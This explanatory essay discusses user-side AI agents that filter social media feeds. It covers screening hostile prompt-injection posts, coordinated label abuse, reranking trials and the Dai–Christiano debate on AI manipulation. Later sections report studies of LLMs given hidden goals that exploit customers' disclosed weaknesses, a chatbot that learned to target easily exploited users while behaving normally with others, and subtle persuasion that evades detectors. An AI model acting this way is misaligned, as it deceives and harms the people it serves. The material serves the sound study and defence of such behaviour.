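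Another defence is to screen posts before the main model reads them. *RAISED* (2026) describes tests with Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta that checks each new piece of input and replaces anything suspicious with a notice. This adds a step for each input, and the classifier may remove a harmless post that discusses prompt injection. The agent should submit posts one at a time, because the classifier replaces a flagged input in full and one bad post could remove a whole batch.

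*Guardian Angels* proposes a deeper remedy, which is to train a model to think like one particular person. An ordinary chatbot is built to serve anyone, so it has no firm basis for deciding whose instructions to follow. The personal model should reject an order in a stranger's post because the person it imitates would find it absurd. The idea is attractive but untested, and the model might still be fooled, since people obey fraudulent messages too.

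### Organised abuse of shared labels

Pooling labels would save users a lot of work, since most people agree about much of what counts as clickbait. When someone suggested this for the "guardian AI" described in the first section, a reader predicted that people would soon organise to flag everything from the other side as clickbait. People already misuse labels such as "spam" this way.

The prediction is credible. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research on Community Notes, a feature of X in which volunteers add context to posts and rate each other's notes. The research found that contributors disproportionately flagged and rated content they disagreed with.

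De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026), in *With a Little Help From My Friends*, studied organised use of the "Not Interested" button. They looked at a recent design called a risk-controlling recommender, which promises to keep the average share of unwanted items below a limit, α. The software predicts how likely each item is to be unwanted and removes those above a cut-off. It sets one cut-off for everybody, based on the reports of a sample of users. If a group reports many items, the software sees more unwanted content and filters everyone's feed more strictly. The share of unwanted items that other users see is then at most

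α − (*K* / (*Q* + 1)) × *r*, or zero if this is negative,

where *Q* is the number of users in the sample, *K* is the number acting together, and *r* is the share of their own recommendations that they report. Suppose that α is 1 per cent and that 40 of 4,000 users report everything they see. The formula gives almost exactly zero, so the software has to remove nearly everything that anyone might dislike.

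The software fills the gaps with items the other users have already seen. In simulations with data from the Chinese video site Kuaishou, repeats rose to as much as 80 per cent of recommendations. A group of 1 per cent of users lowered ranking quality for the others by up to 20 per cent. The worst results occurred when the group knew the platform's hidden risk estimates. In one comparison, a group with that knowledge cut quality by 10 per cent, while a group that relied on the number of likes cut it by 2 per cent.

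The groups could not suppress a chosen type of video because the software counts how many items people report, regardless of type. Reports against one category therefore tightened the filter for every category. A pooled list of clickbait posts would lack this protection, because each label applies to a particular post.

Community Notes is closer to such a list. X publishes a note only when people who usually disagree both find it helpful, which should stop one side from controlling the result. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) tested this with more than 15,000 simulated datasets. It reports that bad raters could completely degrade the system when they made up 5 to 20 per cent of raters, depending on how polarised the others were. Coordinated raters could suppress targeted notes while leaving the rest largely unaffected. X has since tightened its rating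 thresholds and added a second scoring model, but the simulations still suggest that requiring agreement across groups is a weaker defence than it appears.

The person who suggested pooling labels answered the objection by proposing separate groups, each with its own rules. People could belong to several groups, and an algorithm could calculate how much to trust each member. Outsiders could flag whatever they liked without affecting a group that did not trust them.

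This would stop a crude campaign, but small groups may be easy to infiltrate. If the 5 to 20 per cent range applied to a group of 100 people, an attacker would need between 5 and about 25 accounts. Hiring 100 real people to boost a profile costs between $0.80 and $3, according to studies cited by De Toni and colleagues. In a simulation with 100 users, *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) also found that a single bad agent may have more influence when users resemble each other. Letting each user choose whom to trust would keep hired strangers out, but a group of trusted friends could still agree to hide every post from the other side.

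De Toni and colleagues recommend giving each user a personal cut-off based only on that user's reports. Under the strongest attack, this removed about 99 per cent of the repeats and restored much of the lost ranking quality. The method suits a user-side agent, which already keeps a record for one person, but new users have no record. By the researchers' formula, an agent would need at least 99 recorded interactions before it could guarantee keeping unwanted items below 1 per cent. They suggest borrowing settings from friends or similar users at first, but this would let other people influence the filter again.

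A builder could combine these approaches by using pooled labels only to rank posts lower, and letting the user's own corrections override them. Pooled labels are safest for things almost everyone rejects, such as scams. On political posts, where organised flagging is most likely, an agent should rely on its user's instructions instead.

### When many people use agents

If a few thousand people use agents, posters have no reason to change what they write. Wide adoption could alter their incentives. Suppose that a bait post normally reaches 1,000 people and a useful guide by the same author reaches 600. If a share *s* of the audience uses agents, and the agents catch a share *c* of bait, then

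audience for bait = 1,000 × (1 − *s* × *c*)

If agents catch 80 per cent of bait, the guide does as well as the bait once half the audience uses an agent. If posters learn to disguise their bait and agents catch only 40 per cent, the whole audience would have to use one. These figures are invented, but they show why keeping up with posters' disguises matters more as more people use agents.

People without agents might benefit too. If many cyclists stop replying to sneers, the model may show fewer sneers to similar users. But if calmer users withdraw from quarrels, the people who remain may be the angriest, and their feeds could get worse.

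Advertising income would fall if agents reduced the time people spend on a platform. If 40 per cent of users installed one and spent a quarter less time there, total time would fall by 10 per cent. Google's *Allow ads on videos that you watch* argues that advertisements support creators. A fall in income would hurt the author of the brake guide as well as the author of the sneers. A platform might respond by showing more advertisements per hour or charging a subscription. Creators might put more sponsored messages into their own posts, where an agent would find them harder to separate from the rest.

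Large groups of users could also have bargaining power. An agent's maker could ask its users to skip autoplayed videos until the platform turned autoplay off by default. Research on music recommendation suggests that small groups can have an effect too. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024), Baumann and Mendler-Dünner found that fans could make a little-known artist much more visible by reordering their playlists, even when they controlled as little as 0.01 per cent of the training data. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) works out conditions under which users can improve a minority's recommendations by deliberately engaging with its content. In its simulation, this barely reduced overall accuracy.

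Agents would make such campaigns much easier to run, since each person would only have to agree once. But influence over a recommender may not be enough to win concessions from the company. Amazon blocked Muse even though one of the world's largest companies backed it. A platform is more likely to negotiate if users would leave when their agents stopped working, but the record uninstalls of ad blockers suggest that many would give up the agent rather than the platform.

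Whoever runs the agent would also hold some of this power. A company that could redirect a million people's attention could sell that influence to advertisers or political campaigns, or give it up in return for better access to the platform. Users would need to know about each campaign and be able to refuse it without losing the agent's other functions.

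## Measuring whether the agent helps: field experiments

An agent can follow its instructions exactly and still leave its user no better off. The cyclist might see fewer quarrels but sleep just as badly and know less about the new bike lane. Because some outcomes can improve while others get worse, a builder should decide what counts as success before testing the agent.

| Outcome | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
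|---|---|---|
| Regret | Ask the next morning whether the evening's scrolling was worthwhile | People may give the answer they think the builder wants |
| Wellbeing | Ask how often the person has felt cheerful, calm or rested | Work, health and family may matter more than the feed |
| Time | Record minutes spent on every device | A fall isn't always a benefit |
| Knowledge | Ask which of several recent headlines are true | The user may have asked to avoid the news |
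| Attitudes | Ask how warmly the person feels towards another group, from 0 to 100 | The user may not want to feel differently |

### Why time and clicks are ambiguous

Time spent is the easiest of these measures to record but the hardest to interpret. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, two feeds produced visits of the same length, but one feed was worth four times as much to the user. A good agent might even increase time spent, because a feed without quarrels is more pleasant to read.

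It is more informative to compare the time people spend with the time they want to spend:

time gap = |minutes spent − minutes wanted|

An agent can cut the time someone spends on a site without bringing it closer to the time they want to spend. Suppose one person wants to spend 30 minutes a day but spends 60, while another wants to spend 45 and does. If the agent cuts 20 minutes from each person's use, the first goes from 30 minutes over their goal to 10 over, but the second goes from meeting their goal to falling 20 minutes short.

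Clicks have a similar problem. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's popular feed, with the same ten posts in different positions. Participants picked the posts they wanted to read more about, then rated some of the ten. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds of people picking it by about 40 per cent, but did not reliably change their ratings of its relevance, trustworthiness or quality. Participants rarely said that position had influenced them. If an agent moves quarrels down the feed, its user will therefore click on fewer of them, even if the user values them as much as before.

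### Ten days on X

The first strong evidence that an outside tool can change how people feel came from a field experiment on X in the summer of 2024. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5 per cent political. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), describes the method in detail.

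Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their algorithmic feed and sent it to the researchers' server. Software there picked out the political posts, and an LLM checked each one for eight features:

- hostility towards the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
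- social distrust
- a wish to keep a distance from the other side
- biased judgement of political facts

The researchers gave a post one point for each feature it contained and classed it as hostile if it scored at least four. Before the intervention, about 11 per cent of the posts that participants saw were hostile by this measure.

The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds. In a parallel experiment, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds, choosing ones that matched the person's own politics. Each experiment had its own comparison group with unchanged feeds.

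| Difference from the comparison group | Hostile posts moved down (727 people in the experiment) | Hostile posts added (529 people in the experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party after the trial (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while scrolling (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The two experiments agree, which makes the result more convincing, and the effect did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. But the effect is small and uncertain. On average, someone who would have rated the other party at 30 would rate it at 32, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the improvement runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points. Stanford's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) equates two points with about three years of change in American attitudes, which makes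 the effect sound larger than it is because attitudes change by less than a point a year.

The changes in anger and sadness appeared only in people's answers to questions that the extension placed in the feed. After seven days of the altered feed, the researchers also surveyed people about their emotions over the previous week and found no reliable difference. Feeling calmer for half an hour may still be worthwhile, even if it doesn't noticeably change how people remember the week.

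The 2024 version also found no statistically significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, but the trial had so few people that it could easily have missed a real change. Participants reposted 0.46 per cent of posts when the extension moved hostile ones down, against 0.74 per cent in the comparison group, and even that difference was not significant.

### Six months on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge lasted much longer and covered Facebook, X and Reddit. Stray and colleagues chose three ranking methods through a competition among researchers and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, their extension applied one of these methods to each person's feeds, or left the feeds alone:

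- **Raise constructive posts** moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Raise constructive, lower toxic** did the same and also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage.
- **Challenge stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that contradict party stereotypes.
- **Approval from both sides** replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties.
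- **Add news** inserted stories from news sources with a range of political leanings.

Between 1,300 and 1,450 people received each method, and about 2,700 were in the comparison group. The server took the same half-second to return every feed, including unchanged ones, so that slower loading could not explain a difference between groups. The researchers compared how each group changed:

effect = (treated group after − before) − (comparison group after − before)

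For example, if the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other party rose from 40 to 43 points in the comparison group and from 40 to 41.5 in a treated group, the effect would be −1.5 points. This method removes changes that affected everyone, which mattered because the trial ran through a presidential election.

The table shows effects on affective polarisation and people's reported experience of social media, both in standard deviations (SD), and on active minutes a day. A dagger marks results that were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

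| Method | Polarisation | Experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise constructive posts | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Raise constructive, lower toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Challenge stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Approval from both sides | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Add news | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
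| All methods together | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

Overall, polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. Two methods, one that reordered posts and one that added news, each had a significant effect on their own. The better reordering method depended on Perspective API, the scoring service that is about to close.

The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other fell by 1.5 points on the 100-point scale, from an average of about 40. The drop was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Stray and colleagues compare it with the 2.1-point change in the earlier trial on X, but that trial measured only warmth towards the other party. Part of the drop here seems to have come from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which some users would not consider an improvement.

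The trial also had ten preregistered main outcomes, and the polarisation result would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for testing all ten. The result is more credible because all five methods moved polarisation in the same direction and the earlier trial on X found a similar effect.

Overall, the changes in time spent were small: 22 seconds less on Facebook, 12 seconds less on Reddit and 19 seconds more on X. These figures are almost identical to those the researchers report for the two reordering methods alone. The other three methods therefore seem to have contributed almost nothing to them, although "approval from both sides" cut time on X by half a minute a day. The effect on time seems to depend on both the method and the platform.

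The researchers detected no effect on wellbeing, empathy with the other party, support for political violence, or beliefs about the other side's support for violence. They also detected no effect on knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds contained extra news. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

The fall in reported experience matters most for a product that people can uninstall. The researchers asked whether people had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, had an experience that affected them negatively, or seen something they thought was bad for the world. "Add news" reduced polarisation the most but was also the worst for users' experience, so a builder who measured only one of these effects would misjudge the method.

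An experiment on Bluesky found no such conflict. According to Northwestern's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 US users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed maximised predicted engagement, another was chronological, and the third reduced the influence of very frequent posters, made toxic posts less likely to appear and favoured constructive ones.

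Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it. The third feed showed people less toxic material than the engagement feed, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more. But Brady's team built the engagement feed themselves, so the result does not show that people would prefer the third feed to one that a large platform has spent years refining.

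### Whether such small effects matter

The challenge's team argues that they do. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* says that brief interventions, such as watching an advertisement or having a conversation, reduce polarisation by an average of 5.4 points but the effect wears off, whereas a ranking method can keep running. If a platform adopted the method for everyone, users who became less polarised would also share less polarising material, and journalists and politicians would have a reason to write differently.

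These arguments are stronger for a platform than for an agent, because one person's agent does not change what journalists write or what that person's friends see in their feeds. The article also calls the effects of a change in ranking "permanent", but the trial did not test what happened after people removed the extension. Someone who buys an agent mainly to feel warmer towards the other party will probably find the change too small to notice.

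An agent may not reduce polarisation much, because political hostility has many causes outside the feed. It can directly change how many quarrels the cyclist reads at midnight, so its effect on regret or sleep might be much larger, but neither trial measured either outcome.

### Who keeps the agent, and on which device

Stray and colleagues struggled to find people who would install an extension and keep it. More than 255,000 people started the screening survey, and recruitment cost over $400,000, or more than $40 for each person in the final sample.

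| Stage | People | Share of those who installed |
|---|---|---|
| Installed the extension | 17,095 | 100% |
| Kept it for at least a week and joined the sample | 9,386 | 55% |
| Still had it on 10 January 2025 | 5,294 | 31% |
| Answered the final survey | 3,739 | 22% |

People left the treated and comparison groups at similar rates, so the comparison between them is still fair. But the results describe only people who were willing to keep the extension. If it reduced the gap in warmth by 1.5 points for the 55% who kept it and did nothing for those who removed it in the first week, the average benefit among everyone who installed it would be 0.55 × 1.5, or about 0.8 points.

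A real product might keep more of its users than the trial did, or fewer. The participants had not gone looking for a better feed, so they had less reason to keep the extension than someone who chooses an agent. The researchers had offered them $5 for each of two later surveys, and many were confused about when they would be paid, which may explain why so many uninstalled the extension immediately. But users of a real product would not be paid to put up with slow pages or missing posts, and the product might not have a paid engineering team to repair it, as the extension did.

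The lack of phone coverage is a more serious limit. Participants were active on the three sites for an average of about 8.5 minutes a day in the browser that the extension could see, yet about half said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. For those people, the extension may have changed less than a tenth of what they saw. Stray and colleagues reasonably suggest that an agent on the phone would have a larger effect, though nobody has shown this. For now, a desktop extension alone will probably protect only a small part of most users' time on social media, and a fall in desktop time may only mean that people have switched to their phones.

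### What these trials leave untested

In both extension trials, the researchers decided that less partisan hostility would be good for the participants and built tools to reduce it. Nobody asked the participants whether they wanted to feel warmer towards the other party or read posts that challenge stereotypes. Some would have said yes. Others follow politics because they are angry about something, and they might see a tool that reduces that anger as another system designed to influence them.

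Participants also didn't know which version of the feed they had. In the ten-day trial, 74 per cent said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, and the rest guessed at changes that the researchers had not made. Not knowing makes the findings more trustworthy, because people could not adjust their answers to suit the researchers' hopes. But it also makes the trials a poor imitation of a user-side agent, whose user gives it instructions, sees what it has removed and corrects its mistakes. Knowing about the agent might make people more satisfied or tempt them to look at everything it hides.

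By the strictest definition of manipulation discussed earlier, the extension was a hidden influence, although participants had agreed to let researchers alter their feeds. A dishonest maker could also use the same software to make its users angrier, because adding hostile posts changed people's feelings about as much as moving such posts down did.

The trials therefore show that tools outside the platform can slightly change people's attitudes by reordering or adding posts. They do not show that an agent protects users by following their wishes. Research on users' wishes, in turn, provides little evidence about effects on users. Popowski and colleagues measured only which feed people preferred in a single session, and the trials of Bonsai and DiscomfortFilter were very small. Stanford's account of the ten-day trial describes user control as something that "may one day be possible".

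### A trial that could settle the question

A builder could combine the two kinds of research. Every participant would go through the same interview about what they want from their feed, because the interview alone may change how they use social media. The builder would then randomly assign them to three groups:

1. The agent follows the person's own instructions.
2. The agent applies one standard set of rules to everyone, such as moving hostile posts down.
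3. The extension records what happens but leaves the feed alone until the trial ends, when the person gets the full agent.

Comparing the first group with the third shows whether the agent helps, and comparing the first with the second shows whether people's own wishes add anything to rules a researcher could have written. The builder can't completely hide the difference between the groups from participants, since someone who asked for bicycle repair will notice whether it appears. The trial should therefore include some measures that depend less on opinion, such as bedtimes and minutes on each device.

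**Number of people.** For a standard comparison of two equal groups, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, the number needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 16 / *d*²

where *d* is the size of the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.03 SD, like the one on polarisation, would need about 18,000 people per group. Measuring everyone before the trial as well would reduce this number, but it would still be beyond most builders. An effect of 0.2 SD on regret would need only 400. If 22 per cent of those who install the agent answer the final survey, as in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the builder needs about 1,800 installations per group. An agent whose effect on regret is too small to detect in a trial of this size may not be worth the trouble of using.

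**Duration.** The trial should begin with two weeks of measurement and then run for six months. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that people take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm, so a shorter trial might measure the effect of novelty. The builder should then switch the agent off for a month in a randomly chosen half of the first group. This would show whether the benefit lasts without the agent and whether the platform's own recommendations have improved, as they did slightly for the sock puppets on YouTube.

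**Outcomes.** The main outcome should be regret, because it is the closest measure of what a user-side agent is meant to improve. Each week, the builder can ask participants how much they regret the way they spent one randomly chosen evening, including their phone use. The other outcomes should be the time gap, sleep, wellbeing, knowledge of subjects the person wanted to follow, and the person's ratings of a sample of posts that the agent showed or hid. Attitudes towards other groups are worth recording as a possible side effect, but a change in them should count as a success only for people who asked for it.

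Bluesky is the easiest network for such a trial. As Greenwood and Garg point out, researchers can test custom feeds there with ordinary users without partnering with the company. These feeds also work in the phone app. But a custom feed replaces the platform's ranking, so the trial can't show how well an agent copes with a ranking that works against it. The builder would need a second trial for that on a site such as X, probably limited to computers. On either site, the builder should avoid recruiting people who follow each other, because one person's agent could change what a friend in another group sees.

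The builder should publish the signs of failure before the trial starts:

- People with their own instructions regret their evenings as often as people with the standard rules.
- Time on the computer falls, but time on the phone rises by the same amount.
- People know less about subjects they asked to follow.
- The benefit disappears when the analysis includes everyone who was assigned an agent, including those who removed it.
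- Users report a worse experience, even if their attitudes have changed in a direction the builder likes.
- Over six months, users' instructions move towards whatever the platform was already promoting, and users reject the change when they see their original instructions.

Even a clearly successful trial would show only that the agent helped on the platform as it was at the time. Tucker and Allen (2025), in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, warn that later changes to a platform may invalidate earlier findings. After launch, the builder could ask volunteers to let the agent switch itself off in randomly chosen weeks, and keep checking whether they regret those weeks more than the others.

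## Why the defence may be harder to build than the system it opposes

Even if an agent succeeds in a trial, it may not keep up as the systems it opposes improve. In a 2018 post on AI safety, the computer engineer Wei Dai gave a reason to doubt that it could. Dai was writing about future AI systems whose owners use them to change other people's values, but the reasoning also applies to feeds.

### Dai's argument

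1. Many AI systems will serve different owners. An owner can gain by using one to change other people's values, even if those people lose more than the owner gains.
2. Influencing someone has an objective that is easy to measure. The owner only has to check whether the target has accepted the intended values, or has started acting in the owner's interest. AI learns such tasks relatively easily.
3. A defender has to tell manipulation from useful information and discussion, and nobody has a comparable measure for that.
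4. The target could stay safe by cutting off all outside contact, including contact with other people, since they might be repeating what an AI had told them. But this would do great harm to the target's own moral development.

Dai concluded that AI will probably learn to influence people more easily than it learns to protect them. This is the attack-defence asymmetry.

Dai added a second asymmetry, which is that an AI with simple goals has an advantage over one serving someone who has complex values and is unsure of them. People who are sure of their values can tell their AI to block any message that might change those values, but people who think they may be wrong have to let arguments in, and some of those arguments will be manipulative.

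### The two problems side by side

A platform chooses a ranking rule to maximise

the expected value of *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₜ

where each *r* is the engagement it records after showing one post. A user-side agent chooses a filtering rule to maximise

the expected value of *B*

where *B* is how much better off the user is, in their own considered judgement, after everything they have seen. The platform observes a reward at every impression and knows which post produced it. The agent may learn something about *B* the next morning, months later or never, and one answer covers hundreds of posts.

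The agent also has to learn about *B* by asking someone whom the feed has influenced. Each answer is therefore

answer = *B* + noise + *δ*

where *δ* is the change that the influence has made to the person's judgement. Asking more often averages out the noise but leaves *δ* as large as before.

The agent would also have much less data than the recommender. Stray and colleagues recorded about 9,000 engagement events per person in their six-month study. In that time, a user who corrected an agent twice a day would give it about 360 corrections, and a weekly question about regret would yield 26 answers. If each record were an independent yes-or-no answer with even odds, the standard error would be 50/√*n* percentage points, which is 0.5 points for the engagement events, 2.6 for the corrections and 10 for the weekly answers.

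This comparison slightly overstates the platform's advantage, because its owners ultimately want long-term profit and clicks are only a rough guide to that. But a company can still earn a great deal by pursuing clicks, and they are a much worse guide to *B* than to profit.

### Advantages that law or money could change

Platforms have other advantages that do not depend on Dai's argument.

| Platform's advantage | Main cause | What could reduce it |
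|---|---|---|
| Data on all users | Law and ownership | Rights of access to data, or users who pool their records |
| Computing power | Money | Cheaper models, or costs shared among many users |
| Control of the candidate set | Law and company policy | Open protocols, or a duty to share candidates |
| Experiments on millions of people | Money and access | Agent makers who run trials with volunteers |
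| First move | Partly technical | Earlier adoption of agents, and access to past recommendations |

Control over which items are available to rank matters most for a feed. Stray and colleagues' extension received only the top 30 to 50 items that each platform served. Bluesky is open to outside software, which shows that such limits are mainly a business decision.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because judging a day's posts costs little. Branwen's personal model would be far more expensive at first, but its cost should fall.

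Because the platform acts first, the agent also faces a technical problem that no law would remove. A platform may have shaped a person's habits for ten years before they install an agent. Without the kind of baseline discussed earlier, the agent can hardly estimate *δ*.

### How easily AI learns to influence people

There is good evidence that measuring influence makes it easier to produce. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots try to change the political opinions of adults in the United Kingdom. They recorded people's agreement with a statement, from 0 to 100, before and after each conversation. They used 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict how far a reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most.

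This method raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, matching or beating a much larger commercial model. Training models to copy 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no reliable difference. The gain came from using the measured outcome, as Dai would expect. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, one of the chatbots, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

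The same experiments give some reason not to fear far more persuasive AI. Tailoring a chatbot's replies to the individual never added more than 1 point. Choosing among drafts added only about 0.6 points for commercial models, and the researchers projected a gain of 1.6 points from ten times as much computing power. But the newest models they tested date from the first half of 2025, so current ones may well be more persuasive.

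For today's feeds, Dai's premise holds for users' attention but is weaker for their values. Recommenders learn from clicks and watch time, which record what people do but are weak evidence of what they believe. Recommenders also have to choose among existing posts rather than converse with users, and a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A company could move closer to Dai's scenario by having an LLM estimate users' opinions from what they write and training its recommender to change those opinions.

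An experiment with informed volunteers could test how much the ability to measure beliefs would add to a feed's influence. One group would use a recommender trained on clicks, and another would use one trained on measured opinions. If the second recommender moved people's opinions no further than the first, measuring beliefs would add little.

### Whether a defender can recognise manipulation

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, largely accepted the asymmetry in a comment under Dai's post. He agreed that deliberating correctly is "much harder than manipulating values", but gave the problem a somewhat lower priority than Dai did. He later argued that a defender could still keep up.

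He imagined automated systems that read each message before he does and tell him what effect its sender intends. If a manipulator can predict that a message will lead him to act for a reason he would reject on reflection, an equally capable defender can predict this too, and can warn him or withhold the message. On this view, recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as producing one.

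Dai asked how this would work against an AI that imitates an ordinary conversation about ethics while steering towards a chosen conclusion. The AI's argument might contain an error that neither the user nor the user's own AI can find. Christiano replied that such an attacker has to keep choosing messages that favour its conclusion, so its errors will all favour that conclusion too, and a defender will start to notice.

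Manipulation is easier to detect in a sequence of messages than in a single one. Suppose that how strongly ordinary posts favour some conclusion follows a bell curve, and that a manipulator always sends the most favourable of ten posts. On average, that post will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. About 6 per cent of ordinary posts lean at least that far, so one such post is weak evidence of manipulation. But four ordinary posts would average that much only about once in a thousand times.

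The calculation works only if the defender knows what ordinary posts look like. A feed agent sees the posts the platform selected, but not the hundreds the platform passed over. The cyclist's feed might fill with posts in favour of a new bike lane because the recommender ranks them higher, or because the council has just published a good safety study. Christiano conceded that a defender can't see the messages an attacker considered and rejected, so it may mistake selected messages for honest reasoning when the answer depends on things only other people know.

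Defenders also can't yet predict a message's effect very well. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people discussed everyday questions, such as whether to start investing, with a chatbot that sometimes had a hidden goal. Scores from four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion did not track how far people's beliefs changed. When LLMs predicted the change directly, their predictions had correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5 with the actual change, accounting for roughly 9 to 25 per cent of the variation. Attackers have the same difficulty, but they can try many messages and keep whatever works, while a defender has to decide before the user reads the message.

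### What LLMs already know about manipulation

LLMs are trained on many descriptions of sales tricks, propaganda and bad arguments, so a defender starts with some knowledge of manipulation. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested the limits of this knowledge. They asked 15 LLMs to advise fictional customers choosing between two options. After recording which option a model preferred, they secretly instructed it to promote the other.

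In one case, without the hidden instruction, a model recommended a $420 refund over a $150 travel voucher in all 20 trials. With the instruction, it advised a customer to take the voucher because the customer had very little money. Jiang and colleagues call a reply exploitative if it uses what the customer has disclosed as a reason or as pressure to accept the promoted option, whereas ordinary sales talk relies on the merits of the options.

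They then tested how well software could tell the two apart. Guessing would be right half the time. LLMs with no special training averaged at most 62 per cent. Small models trained on labelled examples reached 79 per cent when given only the reply, and 83 per cent when given the customer's message as well.

Within a narrow setting, the researchers measured manipulation by comparing what a model recommends with and without a hidden goal, which weakens the premise that nobody can measure it. A defender could generate its own training data in the same way. The detectors also worked on commercial models that were not in their training data, and rewording the replies to avoid telltale phrases reduced the detectors' performance only slightly.

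Detectors did worse on kinds of weakness they had not been trained to recognise. In one test, the researchers trained them on three kinds of disclosure, such as distress or lack of money, and tested them on a fourth. The chance that a detector scored an exploitative reply above an ordinary one fell from 84 to 73 per cent. On open models, detectors also gave less protection to the customers who most needed it, missing 15 to 29 per cent of exploitative replies to those who had disclosed a weakness, compared with 8 to 16 per cent for those who had said the opposite.

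The LLMs that labelled the data knew the hidden goal and examined each reply sentence by sentence. On clear cases, their labels matched those of human annotators 96 per cent of the time. Knowing the goal seems to make judging much easier. This helps an agent that faces today's feeds, because engagement-optimised recommenders have a known goal. The agent may lack this advantage against a more capable AI, which could pursue any goal on anyone's behalf.

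A manipulative system could also make its persuasion harder to detect by writing more subtly. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, found that openly persuasive text by LLMs can be easier to detect than similar text by people, but subtle persuasion by LLMs consistently made detection worse.

An agent that works for one person has an advantage over outside auditors in detecting targeted manipulation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes simulated therapy chats in which a chatbot learned from users' feedback. Even when only a small fraction of users were easy to exploit, the chatbot learned to target them and behaved normally with everyone else. An auditor who sampled average users could easily miss this, while an agent belonging to one of the targets would see the whole conversation.

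The premise that defenders lack a measure is therefore too strong for familiar tactics and known goals, but still plausible for new tactics and hidden goals. The best test would be to train detectors on manipulation by weaker models and try them on stronger models that use unfamiliar tactics. If the detectors stayed accurate as the gap between the models grew, this part of Dai's argument would be much weaker.

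### Acting last

The agent acts after everyone else and can discard anything before it reaches the user. Christiano compared manipulative messages to bullets, which people mostly avoid by living where others cannot freely shoot at them. In the future he described, he would ignore messages from strangers. People who wanted his attention would put down a deposit or accept legal liability, so they would be penalised for each failed attack.

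Discarding posts is also easier than writing better ones, just as people can often tell that a film is dull without being able to make a good one. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so an agent can catch some persuasive messages simply by checking facts. But the most persuasive chatbots also offered the most information. An agent that blocked whatever was likely to change its user's mind would block many good arguments.

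On today's feeds, the choice between exposure and isolation is not very hard. A feed contains more posts than anyone can read, and the cyclist can still talk to friends and read a newspaper, so losing a few good posts does little harm. Mistaken removals can build up quickly, though, as the earlier base-rate example shows.

Far more persuasive AI would make it harder to decide what to filter out, because friends might pass on its arguments without knowing where they came from. Dai considered a filter that learns what an uncompromised friend would say and treats anything unusual as a warning sign. But people who honestly change their minds also say unusual things. Their own AI might warn them that sharing a new belief would get them blocked, and moral progress would then depend on which beliefs the filters treat as normal.

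Christiano suggested postponing the hardest moral questions until the technology has stabilised, and telling the AI not to treat untrusted material as evidence about what is good. He worried that people would keep arguing online anyway and tell their AI not to protect them. A feed agent that obeys its user would have to comply with that instruction.

Researchers could test whether isolation is becoming the only safe choice by counting how many useful posts an agent must discard to keep unwanted influence at a fixed level. Dai's dilemma would be real if that number rose steadily as attackers improved, but if it stayed low, the agent would keep its advantage from acting last.

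### Simple goals and uncertain people

The second asymmetry clearly describes today's feeds. A recommender maximises one score, while the cyclist wants repair guides, upsetting local news, enough sleep and perhaps a reason to change their mind about helmets. But an agent does not have to represent all these wants. A rule such as "stop at midnight" is as simple as any platform's goal, and the agent can enforce it without understanding why the cyclist wants it. Simple rules protect people well when they already know what they want to prevent.

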